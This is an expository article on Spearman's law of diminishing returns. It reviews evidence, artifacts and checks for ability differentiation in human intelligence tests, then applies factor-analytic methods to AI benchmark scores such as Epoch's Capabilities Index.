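The first component explained more variance in the low group every time, but the difference was significant only at age 7, mainly because of the girls. Arden and Plomin saw this as little evidence for the law, but the average gap of 3 points is close to what Deary's team found in a sample of similar size. Arden and Plomin also excluded children with severe medical problems and anyone scoring more than three standard deviations from the mean. Detterman and Daniel's data suggest that the effect would be largest in some of these children. The result is therefore better evidence for a small effect in ordinary children than for no effect.

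Some larger null results are harder to discount. Arden and Plomin cite Hartmann and Teasdale (2004), whose study of two groups of Danish military draftees, each with more than 25,000 men, did not support the law. Other researchers analyzed large norming samples for the children's Wechsler test from the United States, Canada and Australia, and for the adult test from the same countries and the Netherlands. They found no evidence that g saturation falls with ability or age. Detterman and Daniel, and later the German team, found clear differentiation with Wechsler tests, so the choice of test can't fully explain the conflicting results. The studies also differ in test edition, country and method of analysis.

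Age may account for some of the disagreement. Facon (2004) found no differentiation in French children aged 4 to 9. In 2006, Facon found that the gap between low and high scorers widened with age in a sample aged 7 to 15. The sharp rise in adolescence among the German participants is consistent with this, but Tucker-Drob found little sign of such a change. Breit and colleagues also tested two large samples of adolescents in 2020. In the second, they found little evidence of ability differentiation overall, though it was again greater at older ages.

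Two further null results bear less directly on the hypothesis. Nesselroade and Thompson studied twins aged 49 to 92 and found the same number of factors and the same loadings in high-ability and low-ability groups. Hartung and colleagues found that neither age nor years of education changed the relation between fluid ability and acquired knowledge in American adults. Education is only a rough proxy for ability, since many able people leave school early, and the finding covers one relation between two broad abilities. But fluid ability and acquired knowledge were the only two abilities with significant curves in all three of Tucker-Drob's groups, so the finding is still in tension with Tucker-Drob's.

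Together, the studies make it likely that correlations between tests fall somewhat as ability rises, though the size of the fall varies with the sample, the tests and the method. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports that support for this pattern has been less consistent in studies that use newer structural models than in those that compare groups. The evidence is thin for the most able few percent, the group most relevant to an analogy with frontier AI models.

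### Why abilities might separate

Spearman's comparison of g to coal illustrates the finding but does not explain it. Arden and Plomin note that he offered no mechanism and was tentative even about the comparison.

Detterman and Daniel proposed that a process every task relies on can act as a bottleneck. If it works badly, it holds performance on all tasks down to about the same level. Suppose each score is the lower of a person's skill at the task and the limit set by the central process. Two people both have skills of 50, 65 and 80 on three tasks. If the central limit is 45 for one and 90 for the other, the second scores 50, 65 and 80, but the first scores 45 on everything, so the first person's uneven skills don't show in their scores.

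In Anderson's theory of minimal cognitive architecture, likewise, independent mental procedures handle different kinds of problem, and a single basic mechanism limits how complex they can be. The faster the mechanism, the less it limits them. Der and Deary (2003) found partial support for the role of speed. Reasoning had a curved relation to simple reaction time, as the differentiation hypothesis predicts, but a straight line was enough to describe its relation to more complex reaction-time tasks.

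A bottleneck should stop mattering once a person is well above it. Correlations should therefore drop steeply at low ability and then level off, as they do across Detterman and Daniel's bands. Tucker-Drob's finding of similar curves among people close to the average is harder to explain with a strict version of the theory, unless the central process still limits many of them.

Deary's team compared intelligence to money. Poor households spend mostly on food and housing, so their budgets look alike, while rich ones can follow their interests. Tucker-Drob made a related suggestion, that complex skills are combinations of simpler ones. A person who has mastered more simple skills has more specialties to choose from, and people at that level will choose different ones.

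If these explanations are right, abilities should become less correlated as children grow more capable, and more correlated again in old age. Tucker-Drob found no such pattern, and some loadings changed in the opposite direction. He suggested, while acknowledging that it was a guess, that the demands on children rise with their abilities, so older children have no more capacity to spare. Differentiation would then depend on ability relative to the demands of one's surroundings, rather than on absolute ability.

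Cattell's investment theory holds that children develop separate bodies of knowledge by applying their general reasoning ability to particular subjects, depending on interest and opportunity. Researchers usually tested the theory by checking whether g loadings fall with age, with mixed results. Bardach and colleagues argued that they should look instead for growing variance specific to each subject, because a child who practices mathematics gets better at mathematics without necessarily getting better at broad reasoning. Their data fit this version. Loadings on g showed no consistent trend over the seven waves, while the loading of mathematics scores on a factor specific to mathematics rose from −.03 at kindergarten entry to .41 in fourth grade. For working memory, the specific loading rose from .08 to .54, which raised the specific factor's share of the variance from less than 1% to 29%.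 Because each domain had only one test, some of this increase may reflect skill at that test rather than in the whole domain.

Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, makes the opposite prediction about age. It holds that mental abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow, as when better reading makes it easier to learn science. This mutual help produces the general factor, so g loadings should rise during childhood. Several findings fit this prediction, including the strengthening of g from age eight to early adulthood in the German data and a few rising loadings in Tucker-Drob's data. Among the twins Arden and Plomin studied, the first component grew from 48% of the variance at age 7 to 54% at age 10, though the children took different tests at each age. Bardach and colleagues found stable g loadings, which fit neither theory in its simple form. Their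 results suggest that both processes may operate at once, with skills such as working memory supporting school subjects while children also invest effort in particular subjects.

Mutualism competes with investment theory mainly as an account of how abilities develop. It does not by itself predict that abilities are less correlated among the most able children of a given age, so it could be right about development even if a bottleneck explains ability differentiation.

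### Reading one IQ score

Schools and clinics often use full-scale IQ, a composite score from a battery of tests, to decide on placement or treatment. Petrova reports that the German researchers recommend varying the margin of error by age and ability instead of using one margin for everyone. Based on the researchers' results, a high IQ score for someone in their twenties would need an especially wide margin.

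The reason is that a test with a lower loading contains less information about g. Take a battery of ten equally good tests, with a unique variance of 0.36 each and slopes that fall from 0.8 at average ability to 0.6 and 0.4 at one and two standard deviations above. The standard error of the resulting estimate of g is

√(0.36 / 10) / slope

The 95% margin is then about ±7 IQ points at an IQ of 100, ±9 at 115 and ±14 at 130. These slopes are illustrative and decline more steeply than many published ones.

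The wider margin applies to the estimate of g and doesn't necessarily make IQ worse at predicting any particular ability. In this example, the typical error in using IQ to predict the score on one more test stays at about 0.63 at every level, because the lower slope offsets the larger error in g. Tucker-Drob's model held the unique variances constant, so his curves don't show that residual scatter is larger among able people.

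Tucker-Drob nevertheless expected general composites to predict less, and specific abilities more, among high scorers. Coward and Sackett (1990) had found no departure from a linear relation between general ability and job performance. But Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) followed adolescents from the top 1% for about 25 years and found that the balance between their mathematics and verbal SAT scores strongly predicted whether their later achievements were literary or scientific. A psychologist advising a student at that level would do well to look at the separate scores, however high the total is.

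## How the pattern can appear without real differentiation

Correlations, loadings and curves can all change with ability even when the relationships among people's abilities stay the same. The change can come from who takes the tests, from the tests themselves, or from how researchers score them.

### Range restriction

Suppose each test score is the sum of a person's g and a unique part with a variance of 1. In a group where g has a variance of 4, any two tests correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or .80, and the first component of four tests accounts for (1 + 3 × .80)/4, or 85%, of the variance. In a group where g has a variance of 1, the tests correlate at .50 and the first component accounts for 62.5%. The loadings are the same in both groups, and so is the spread of people's scores around their g. A researcher who compared only the percentages would still find a drop of 22.5 points, about as large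 as the widest gap in the human studies.

A much smaller difference in the spread of g could produce the more typical gaps. Deary's team found a 7.4-point gap after splitting Irish pupils by verbal reasoning. That gap would arise with constant loadings if the seven tests measured g equally well and g's standard deviation was 19% smaller among the high scorers. When the team matched the groups for spread, the gap shrank to about 2 points.

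Researchers who know how much narrower a group is than the population can also correct its correlations. For a group selected on one of two tests, Thorndike's formula is

corrected r = k × r / √(1 + r² × (k² − 1))

where k is the standard deviation of that test in the population divided by its standard deviation in the group. A correlation of .28 in a group with half the population's spread becomes .50, and so does a correlation of .42 in a group with four-fifths of it. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter everywhere, so if two groups still disagree after the correction, spread alone can't be the reason.

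### Ceilings

A ceiling effect weakens correlations at the top because scores there reflect differences in ability less well. On a test of 40 equally hard questions that follows the Rasch model, a small gain in ability adds more than five times as many correct answers for people who get half the questions right as for people who get 95% right. Luck also affects scores less near the ceiling, but this drop is much smaller. If someone took the test repeatedly without learning from it, the standard deviation of their scores would be 3.2 questions at the 50% level and 1.4 at the 95% level.

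If a middling group and an able group, each with a standard deviation of half a logit (the Rasch model's unit of ability), take two such tests of the same ability, the tests correlate at about .70 in the middling group and about .36 in the able one. The unexplained variance also shrinks as scores approach the ceiling, which helps distinguish this effect from true differentiation, in which that variance should stay level or grow.

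High-ability groups often score near a test's maximum. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* describes mathematically gifted children who averaged 16.6 out of 19 on an arithmetic test. The study notes that the test's correlations with other tests are probably too low, and suggests Thorndike's correction. The correction can adjust for a narrow spread of ability, but it can't recover differences that the test never recorded. *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement* reports that fewer than about 5% of ninth-graders had perfect scores on any of the ability tests, which were at a level meant for able students of that age. Even so, the study notes that its correlations underestimate the true ones.

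Fogarty and Stankov argued that tests correlate wherever they separate people well, but the data from their 45 schoolboys fit this explanation poorly. On the harder double task, the low group answered 28% correctly and the high group 47%, but the standard deviations were almost the same (13 and 14 points) and the reliabilities were similar. The tests therefore separated the boys about equally well in both groups, yet only the high group's scores were clearly correlated. With so few boys, chance may be the better explanation.

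### Scales with unequal units

A test can also produce false differentiation if its points stand for different amounts of ability at different levels. Tucker-Drob simulated tests with mostly easy questions, mostly hard questions, or a balance of the two, and plotted the number of correct answers against true ability. Only the balanced test gave a straight line. Adding easy or hard questions bent the line in ways that could resemble differentiation or its opposite.

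Suppose a score rises by 0.8 for each unit of g, with a residual standard deviation of 0.6, so that g accounts for 64% of the variance around any level. If the scale is then compressed above the mean, so that each point there becomes three-quarters of a point, the slope above the mean falls to 0.6 and the residual standard deviation to 0.45, but g still accounts for 0.36/(0.36 + 0.2025), or 64%, of the variance. A model that keeps the residual standard deviation at 0.6 throughout, as Tucker-Drob's would, gives a share of 50%. His results therefore depend heavily on the scale having equal units.

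Stretching a scale can hide real differentiation in the same way. If the slope really falls from 0.8 to 0.6 above the mean while the residuals stay the same, stretching the upper half by a third brings the slope back to 0.8. The differentiation then appears as larger residuals, which a researcher who looks only at loadings will miss. Korneev and colleagues note that the same problem affects research on gene-environment interaction, where R. A. Fisher had already observed that rescaling a variable could change the interaction.

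Skewed scores are a common sign of unequal units. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearmanʹs law of diminishing returns*, simulated tests with different amounts of skew and compared low and high scorers in the traditional way. A long upper tail produced differentiation, and a long lower tail produced the reverse. The skew required was well within the range that researchers usually ignore, and data from a study of twins reared apart showed broadly the same pattern. A ceiling also gives scores a long lower tail, but in the example above it has the opposite effect, weakening correlations at the top. Researchers therefore can't tell from the amount of skew which way the results are biased, because the direction depends on what caused the skew.

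### Simulations with a known answer

Korneev and colleagues tested whether moderated factor analysis, which lets loadings and residuals change with g, can tell these causes apart. Their real data came from 11,335 military school recruits, who had taken ten tests with 30 multiple-choice tasks each. They used four of the tests (analogies, syllogisms, memory for shapes and verbal memory) and removed 164 recruits who seemed to be guessing. Scores on all four had a long lower tail.

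They then made three artificial data sets whose correlations resembled the real ones. One contained true differentiation.

Korneev and colleagues also simulated tests with too many easy tasks. They started with normally distributed scores, then raised distances below the mean to the power 1.08 and distances above it to the power 0.93. This moved a score two standard deviations above the mean to 1.91, and a score two below it to −2.11. These small changes were enough to match the skew in the recruits' scores.

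For the remaining data set, they simulated 17,000 people and kept the 12,218 with first-component scores below 0.3, as if the most able had gone elsewhere. This range restriction alone cut the average correlation between tests of different kinds from about .57 to .33. They also made a normalized version of this truncated sample, replacing each score with the value a person of the same rank would have on a bell curve.

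The table shows how the loadings and residuals changed with g in a model where both could change at the same time. Each range covers the four tests. True differentiation should give negative numbers for the loadings and positive ones for the residuals.

| Data | Change in loadings | Change in residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, true differentiation | −.061 to −.046 | .067 to .075 |
| Simulated, too many easy tasks | .001 to .042 | −.128 to −.108 |
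| Simulated, truncated sample | −.049 to −.018 | .003 to .036 |
| Simulated, truncated sample, normalized | −.103 to −.084 | .094 to .113 |
| Recruits, number correct | −.020 to .007 | −.191 to −.054 |
| Recruits, normalized | −.046 to −.023 | −.001 to .047 |
| Recruits, item response scores | −.037 to −.001 | −.179 to .010 |

The normalized truncated sample contains no differentiation, yet it shows the pattern expected from differentiation more strongly than the data that do contain it. Truncation removed the upper tail, and normalization created a new one by stretching the top of the scale. This also stretched the unexplained scatter there, so the residuals seem to grow with g.

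The data with too many easy tasks are easier to recognize, because their residuals fall. But when Korneev and colleagues let only the loadings change, the coefficients for these data were between −.046 and −.018, similar to the −.031 to −.018 for true differentiation. Researchers who examined only the loadings would probably have confused the two.

The recruits' results depend on the scoring. When scores were normalized, loadings fell on all four tests and residuals rose significantly on two. When the score was the number of correct answers, loadings hardly changed and residuals fell sharply. Only 15% of the tasks were too hard for more than 60% of the recruits, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the tasks were easy or the recruits were able. Korneev and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly distinguish true differentiation from the artificial data without it. They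 doubted that any method based on conventional test scores could distinguish true differentiation from a selected sample with normalized scores. Korneev (2021) extended the approach with simulated samples of about 10,000, and treated residuals that grow with g as a separate case from differentiation, from a lopsided distribution of g, and from an excess of easy tasks.

### Disturbance

Even a perfectly scaled test measures performance on one day. Someone who is ill, unmotivated or confused by the language of the test will do badly on everything, and these people end up in the low-scoring group.

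Suppose two tests measure unrelated abilities, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. In the low group, half the people are unwell and lose 30 points on both tests. This raises the variance of each test from 225 to 450 and their covariance from 0 to 225, so the tests correlate at 225/450, or .50. In a high group with nobody unwell, they correlate at 0.

Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated 10,000 people at a time with 15 test scores each, and multiplied all of a person's scores by one number between 0 and 1 to represent disturbance. They grouped people by one test and analyzed only the other 14, which is the usual precaution. The first component still explained less variance in the higher-scoring groups, however they distributed the disturbance, but this trend disappeared when there was no disturbance.

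Newer methods only partly protected against false findings of differentiation. Sorjonen and Melin required three signs of differentiation: a distribution of g with a long lower tail, residuals that grow with g, and curved loadings. When nothing disturbed performance, none of 1,000 simulations showed all three. When disturbance left most people near their true level but put a few far below it, 81% of simulations showed all three. Other distributions of disturbance usually produced the last two signs but skewed g in the opposite direction, so none of those simulations showed all three.

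Sorjonen and Melin consider it realistic that a minority of people perform far below their ability, but their simulation used a large amount of disturbance. The average person lost a tenth of their score (10 points for someone with a true score of 100), and about 4% of people lost more than three-tenths. The simulation shows that disturbance can produce the whole pattern, but it doesn't estimate how much disturbance has contributed to published results.

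The paper also acknowledges that the "disturbance" could be a lasting deficit in a process that every task needs. In that case the pattern would be real, and Detterman and Daniel's bottleneck would explain it. Testing people once can't distinguish an illness from a lasting deficit, but testing them again might, since an illness usually passes.

### Average performance and variability

Two of the signs that Sorjonen and Melin used also depend on how a person's variability relates to their average. They examined this dependence with Guy Madison in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, using intelligence tests taken by 225 Brazilian students, reaction times from 2,133 people, 415 Olympic decathlon performances and 15 years of income for 5,299 Americans.

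In the first three data sets, people with better averages varied less (correlations of −.42, −.71 and −.22). The estimated general ability had a long lower tail, as differentiation requires, but the residuals shrank as ability rose, which is incompatible with differentiation. In the income data, by contrast, high earners' incomes varied more from year to year (a correlation of .60), the general factor had a long upper tail, and the residuals grew as the factor rose.

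The researchers then cut each data set into strips chosen to make the link between average and variability positive, negative or close to zero. Both signs generally followed the link, though more closely in some data sets than in others. Weighted by size, only 1.3% of the 2,469 strips had both a long lower tail and growing residuals.

They suggest that the pattern may start with ceiling and floor effects. Near a ceiling, a strong person's scores bunch close to the maximum, so the person looks consistent. A study that requires both signs may therefore miss real differentiation, which makes the null results from newer methods less damaging to Spearman's law than they seem. The positive link between ability and variation in a person's scores is also not always an artifact. If able people really have more uneven profiles, their scores will vary more around their own average, which produces the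 same link.

### How much of the human evidence survives

Most of the evidence for differentiation comes from comparisons of low and high scorers, which are also the most vulnerable to these problems. According to Korneev and colleagues, only a little more than half of the studies in Blum and Holling's meta-analysis directly confirmed the hypothesis. The effect has been steady over a century, but this is only weak evidence that it is real, because tests designed for the average person would produce the same artifact in every generation.

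Researchers mainly respond by normalizing the scores, using item response scaling, or choosing tests with enough headroom. Arden and Plomin, who found only a small gap among British twins, had normalized the scores by rank. This is reasonable in a broad population sample, where ability is probably close to normally distributed, but in a selected sample it can create the pattern even without real differentiation.

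In Tucker-Drob's simulation, scores from the Rasch model, a form of item response scaling, stayed close to a straight line even on tests with mostly easy or mostly hard questions. In his real data, none of the seven abilities had scores piled up at either end. But the tests had fewer questions at the extremes, so precision there was still a concern. In the 40-question example above, the standard error of a Rasch score grows from about 0.3 logits in the middle to 0.7 near the ceiling. Because scaling can equalize the units but can't restore the lost information, Tucker-Drob's similar results for people near the average, where questions were plentiful, are especially valuable. They also make disturbance a less likely explanation, since most people who had done very badly would have fallen outside that range.

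The mathematics and reading tests used by Bardach and colleagues had both scaling and headroom. Every child first answered 18 questions, and the result determined whether the rest of the test was easy, medium or hard. The science test did not adjust its difficulty in this way, yet the curves for mathematics were at least as strong as those for science in most years.

The study's largest coefficient came from the card-sorting task, which did not use item response scaling. In the early years, the score was the number of cards sorted correctly, up to 18, and later it combined accuracy and speed. Without card sorting, 19 of the remaining 27 coefficients are negative, six are not significant and two are positive. The direction of the finding does not change, but these coefficients describe the same children repeatedly, so they are not 27 independent tests.

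PsyPost's *How age and ability alter the structure of human intelligence* calls general intelligence "dramatically weaker" in highly capable people. That description fits some of the recent German results better than it fits the literature as a whole. The German team's own paper, *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, describes earlier evidence as inconclusive. Modest differentiation across the ordinary range of ability seems likely, because it appears in large samples with well-scaled scores. Its size is much less certain, and claims that rest only on a drop in correlations deserve little weight.

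### A checklist for tests of differentiation

These checks apply to any set of test-takers, including AI models, whose benchmarks also have ceilings.

- **Spread.** Compare groups with a similar spread of general ability, or correct for the difference. Choose the groups with a measure that the analysis leaves out.
- **Headroom.** Check that the strongest test-takers are well below the maximum score and the weakest well above the minimum or the level of guessing. Repeat the analysis without any test that fails.
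- **Units.** Use a scale with a defensible claim to equal units, then repeat the analysis with another reasonable scoring method. If the sign of the result changes, the data don't support a conclusion.
- **Loadings and residuals.** Let both change with ability in the same model, and report each separately.
- **Measurement error.** Estimate it at every level of ability, and work out how much of the drop in correlations it would cause alone.
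- **Disturbance.** Look for test-takers who failed for reasons other than ability. Test them again, or find out whether the result depends on them.
- **Selection and shared trends.** Describe who is missing from the sample and why. Separate differences in ability from age, date or anything else that moves all the scores together.
- **A simulated comparison.** Generate data with the same sample size, skew, question difficulty and selection but constant loadings and residuals. Run the same analysis on them, and count only an effect larger than these data usually produce.
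- **Replication.** Look for the effect on several different tests and in a second, independent sample.

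## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and their scores usually correlate more strongly across benchmarks than people's scores do across tests. Researchers disagree about how many abilities explain this pattern and whether any of them should be called general. These questions are hard to settle partly because psychologists developed their methods for samples of separate people, and a set of AI models is an unusual substitute for such a sample.

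### Models as test-takers

Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and publish the result, so public leaderboards contain many near-copies. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. They removed near-duplicates with a clustering algorithm and dropped models no longer on the site, which left 2,415. Removing models whose names and sizes closely matched another's left 591. The results were much the same in the larger and smaller samples, so near-copies did not create the pattern. Still, many of the 591 presumably descend from the same few base models, so the effective sample size is below 591.

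Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that models form a population in the statistical sense. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes so quickly that factors found in one year may not appear the next. Models also have known design features, above all their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), that affect nearly all of their scores, whereas no comparable features are known in people.

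Developers also tune models toward benchmarks they know, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do so more aggressively. This tuning can raise the correlations between scores if a developer prepares a model for every popular benchmark at once, or lower them if it concentrates on one.

Unlike people, models don't get tired during long tests. The median test in Ilić and Gignac's study had 300 questions, and the median reliability, the share of score variance that isn't measurement error, was .97.

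### One factor, three or eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first factor analyses of language models. It covered 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was .56. Three factors, which the team labeled comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. Comprehension correlated at .51 with reasoning and .43 with language modeling, but language modeling and reasoning correlated at only .22.

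The language-modeling factor is based on tests of how well a model predicts text, which perplexity also measures. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, was associated with higher reasoning scores (.44) and lower language-modeling scores (−.50). All these figures are rough because they come from only 29 models. The 95% interval for the .22 figure, for example, runs from −.14 to .53. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, with a fit index of .70, while researchers usually want at least .90.

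Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities under a general one: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A simpler model fitted acceptably, with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with typically 40% to 50% in people. The mean correlation between tests was .73, compared with .45 to .50 in people.

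Measurement error accounts for between a sixth and a little over half of this gap. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of the adult Wechsler subtests at .88 officially and .75 to .80 in practice. Correcting for measurement error raises a human correlation of .475 to between .54 and .63, and raises the models' correlation from .73 to .75. The choice of tests probably explains much of the rest. Nine of the 12 scores came from questions in a single benchmark, MMLU, none of the tests was spatial, and the three measures of subject knowledge correlated at .98 or .99.

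Later studies with newer models and more varied benchmarks still find a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape. Only one factor passed. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above .76. This study and the earlier one share few, if any, tests, so the rise from 65.6% to 75% doesn't show that the general factor has strengthened over time.

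Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reported a very different number of skills in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from the method. They kept every factor that explained more variance than a single task would and aimed to cover 85% of the total variance, which is a looser standard than parallel analysis. They also required the skills to be uncorrelated, so a general ability behind all eight could not appear as a correlation among them.

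Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, cited at the start, used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of the sizes of their scores. It didn't fit factors. The median correlation was .73 overall, .68 across categories (math, coding, reasoning and other) and .79 within them. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, even a rank correlation of .9 isn't significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, so the medians are more trustworthy than the correlation for any single pair.

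### How Epoch AI estimates its index

Most models have scores on only a few of the available benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A plain average would favor models tested on easier benchmarks, so the ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

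The formula comes from item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch reports as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

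| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The fitting procedure estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce all the observed scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. For example, if one model has taken only older tests and another only newer ones, a third that took some of each shows how much harder the newer tests are, which puts all three on one scale.

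Epoch anchors that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because the scores alone don't determine its zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Because their values are fixed, the two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

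Ho and colleagues originally found the best values by least squares, which minimizes the squared differences between predicted and observed scores. Epoch now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. A model's ECI is the average of its range, published with a 90% interval. Each benchmark has its own amount of noise, which shrinks toward the ends of the scale:

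standard deviation = 2s × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the standard deviation when μ is 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points when μ is 90%. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability. The method does not use release dates, developers or training compute.

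A single ECI score can hide uneven performance across benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI but only 39% on WeirdML. The first score alone implies an ECI of about 150 and the second about 140. If these were its only scores and the benchmark values stayed fixed, least squares would give about 148, because ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark and counts for more. At 148, the formula predicts 65% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML. The model does 7 points better than predicted on ARC-AGI and 17 points worse on WeirdML, but it gets the same ECI as a model that scores exactly as predicted on both. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialized model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain.

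### Why the index has one dimension

Epoch AI calls it over-simplified to assume that one number can capture a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues made that assumption because few researchers had tried to combine benchmarks, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work. Their formula explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

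They also checked the index against an external measure, METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of these horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Both figures are partly due to the wide range of models, since almost any test can separate a 2020 model from a 2025 one.

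The prediction errors also differed by company. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

The formula also gives each benchmark one slope that applies to every model. This slope serves as the benchmark's loading, so the ECI cannot represent loadings that are lower among stronger models, and ability differentiation could appear only in the errors.

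### Scores for single domains

Epoch also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, for mathematics and software engineering Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability by least squares, using only benchmarks from that domain. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on math benchmarks like a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

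The benchmark pool for the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks for the Cyber ECI and refitted the whole set before estimating capability in that domain.

These domain scores compare a model with other models, so they can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster in one domain than in another. If every developer's models improved fastest at mathematics, the general fit would give math benchmarks steeper slopes, and the Math ECI would still rise at the same pace as the general one. Equal growth across the domain scores is therefore not evidence against differentiation. The scores are better suited to finding models, or families of models, whose profiles differ from the rest.

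### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis, run in late 2025 on the data behind Epoch's index. This method doesn't assume in advance that one dimension is enough to describe the scores. The analysis included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, using the best score for models with several reasoning settings. Epoch filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

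The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight, the weights ranged from .30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to .19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Half the variance is noticeably less than the share in the factor studies. If Epoch standardized the scores, that share corresponds to an average correlation of a little under .5, well below the median of .68 across categories. Leaving out the older benchmarks may explain some of the difference, since their scores span the widest range of models.

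Only one other component stood out from random data, and only barely. Its largest positive weights were on agentic tasks, such as office work in The Agent Company (.42) and operating a computer in OSUniverse (.37) and OSWorld (.35). Its largest negative weights were on understanding video (−.35), visual physics (−.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−.26). Epoch's author first read this as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and perhaps math, while a colleague linked the pattern to Claude. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

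The author describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to provide them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

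The pattern has since become less clear. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models still did better in software engineering than their general scores implied. But the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECI, closer than those of earlier versions. A weakness that a developer can largely remove within a few model generations fits the contingent world well, but a deep ability that raised math scores late would produce the same trend.

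### Is the general factor only model size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for scale. Kearns analyzed scores for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The mean rank correlation between tasks was .64. In an ordinary factor model with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five. The logarithm of parameter count predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

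Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets the number of parameters influence every capability directly, and it converts each score to a scale without a floor or ceiling:

transformed score = log((score − chance) / (1 − score))

where chance is the score expected from guessing. The single dominant factor then disappears, and Kearns concludes that it was illusory. But Kearns also fitted a version that transformed the scores and left size out:

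| Scores | Size in the model | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The change in units had already split the factor, and adding size to the model made almost no further difference. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so a more general ability may still underlie them.

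Kearns tested the role of model size more directly by predicting each task score from the number of parameters, subtracting the prediction and correlating what remained. The mean correlation fell from .64 to .48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but most of it remains. Ilić and Gignac similarly found a correlation of .54 between parameters and the general factor, so size accounted for about 29% of the variance in that factor, too little for a regulator to replace the tests with a parameter count.

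The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks somewhat better than a model based on principal components, with smaller errors on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Kearns's results give more reason to distrust the exact share of variance that any study reports than to dismiss the general factor, because that share depends heavily on how researchers scale the scores.

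### Release dates

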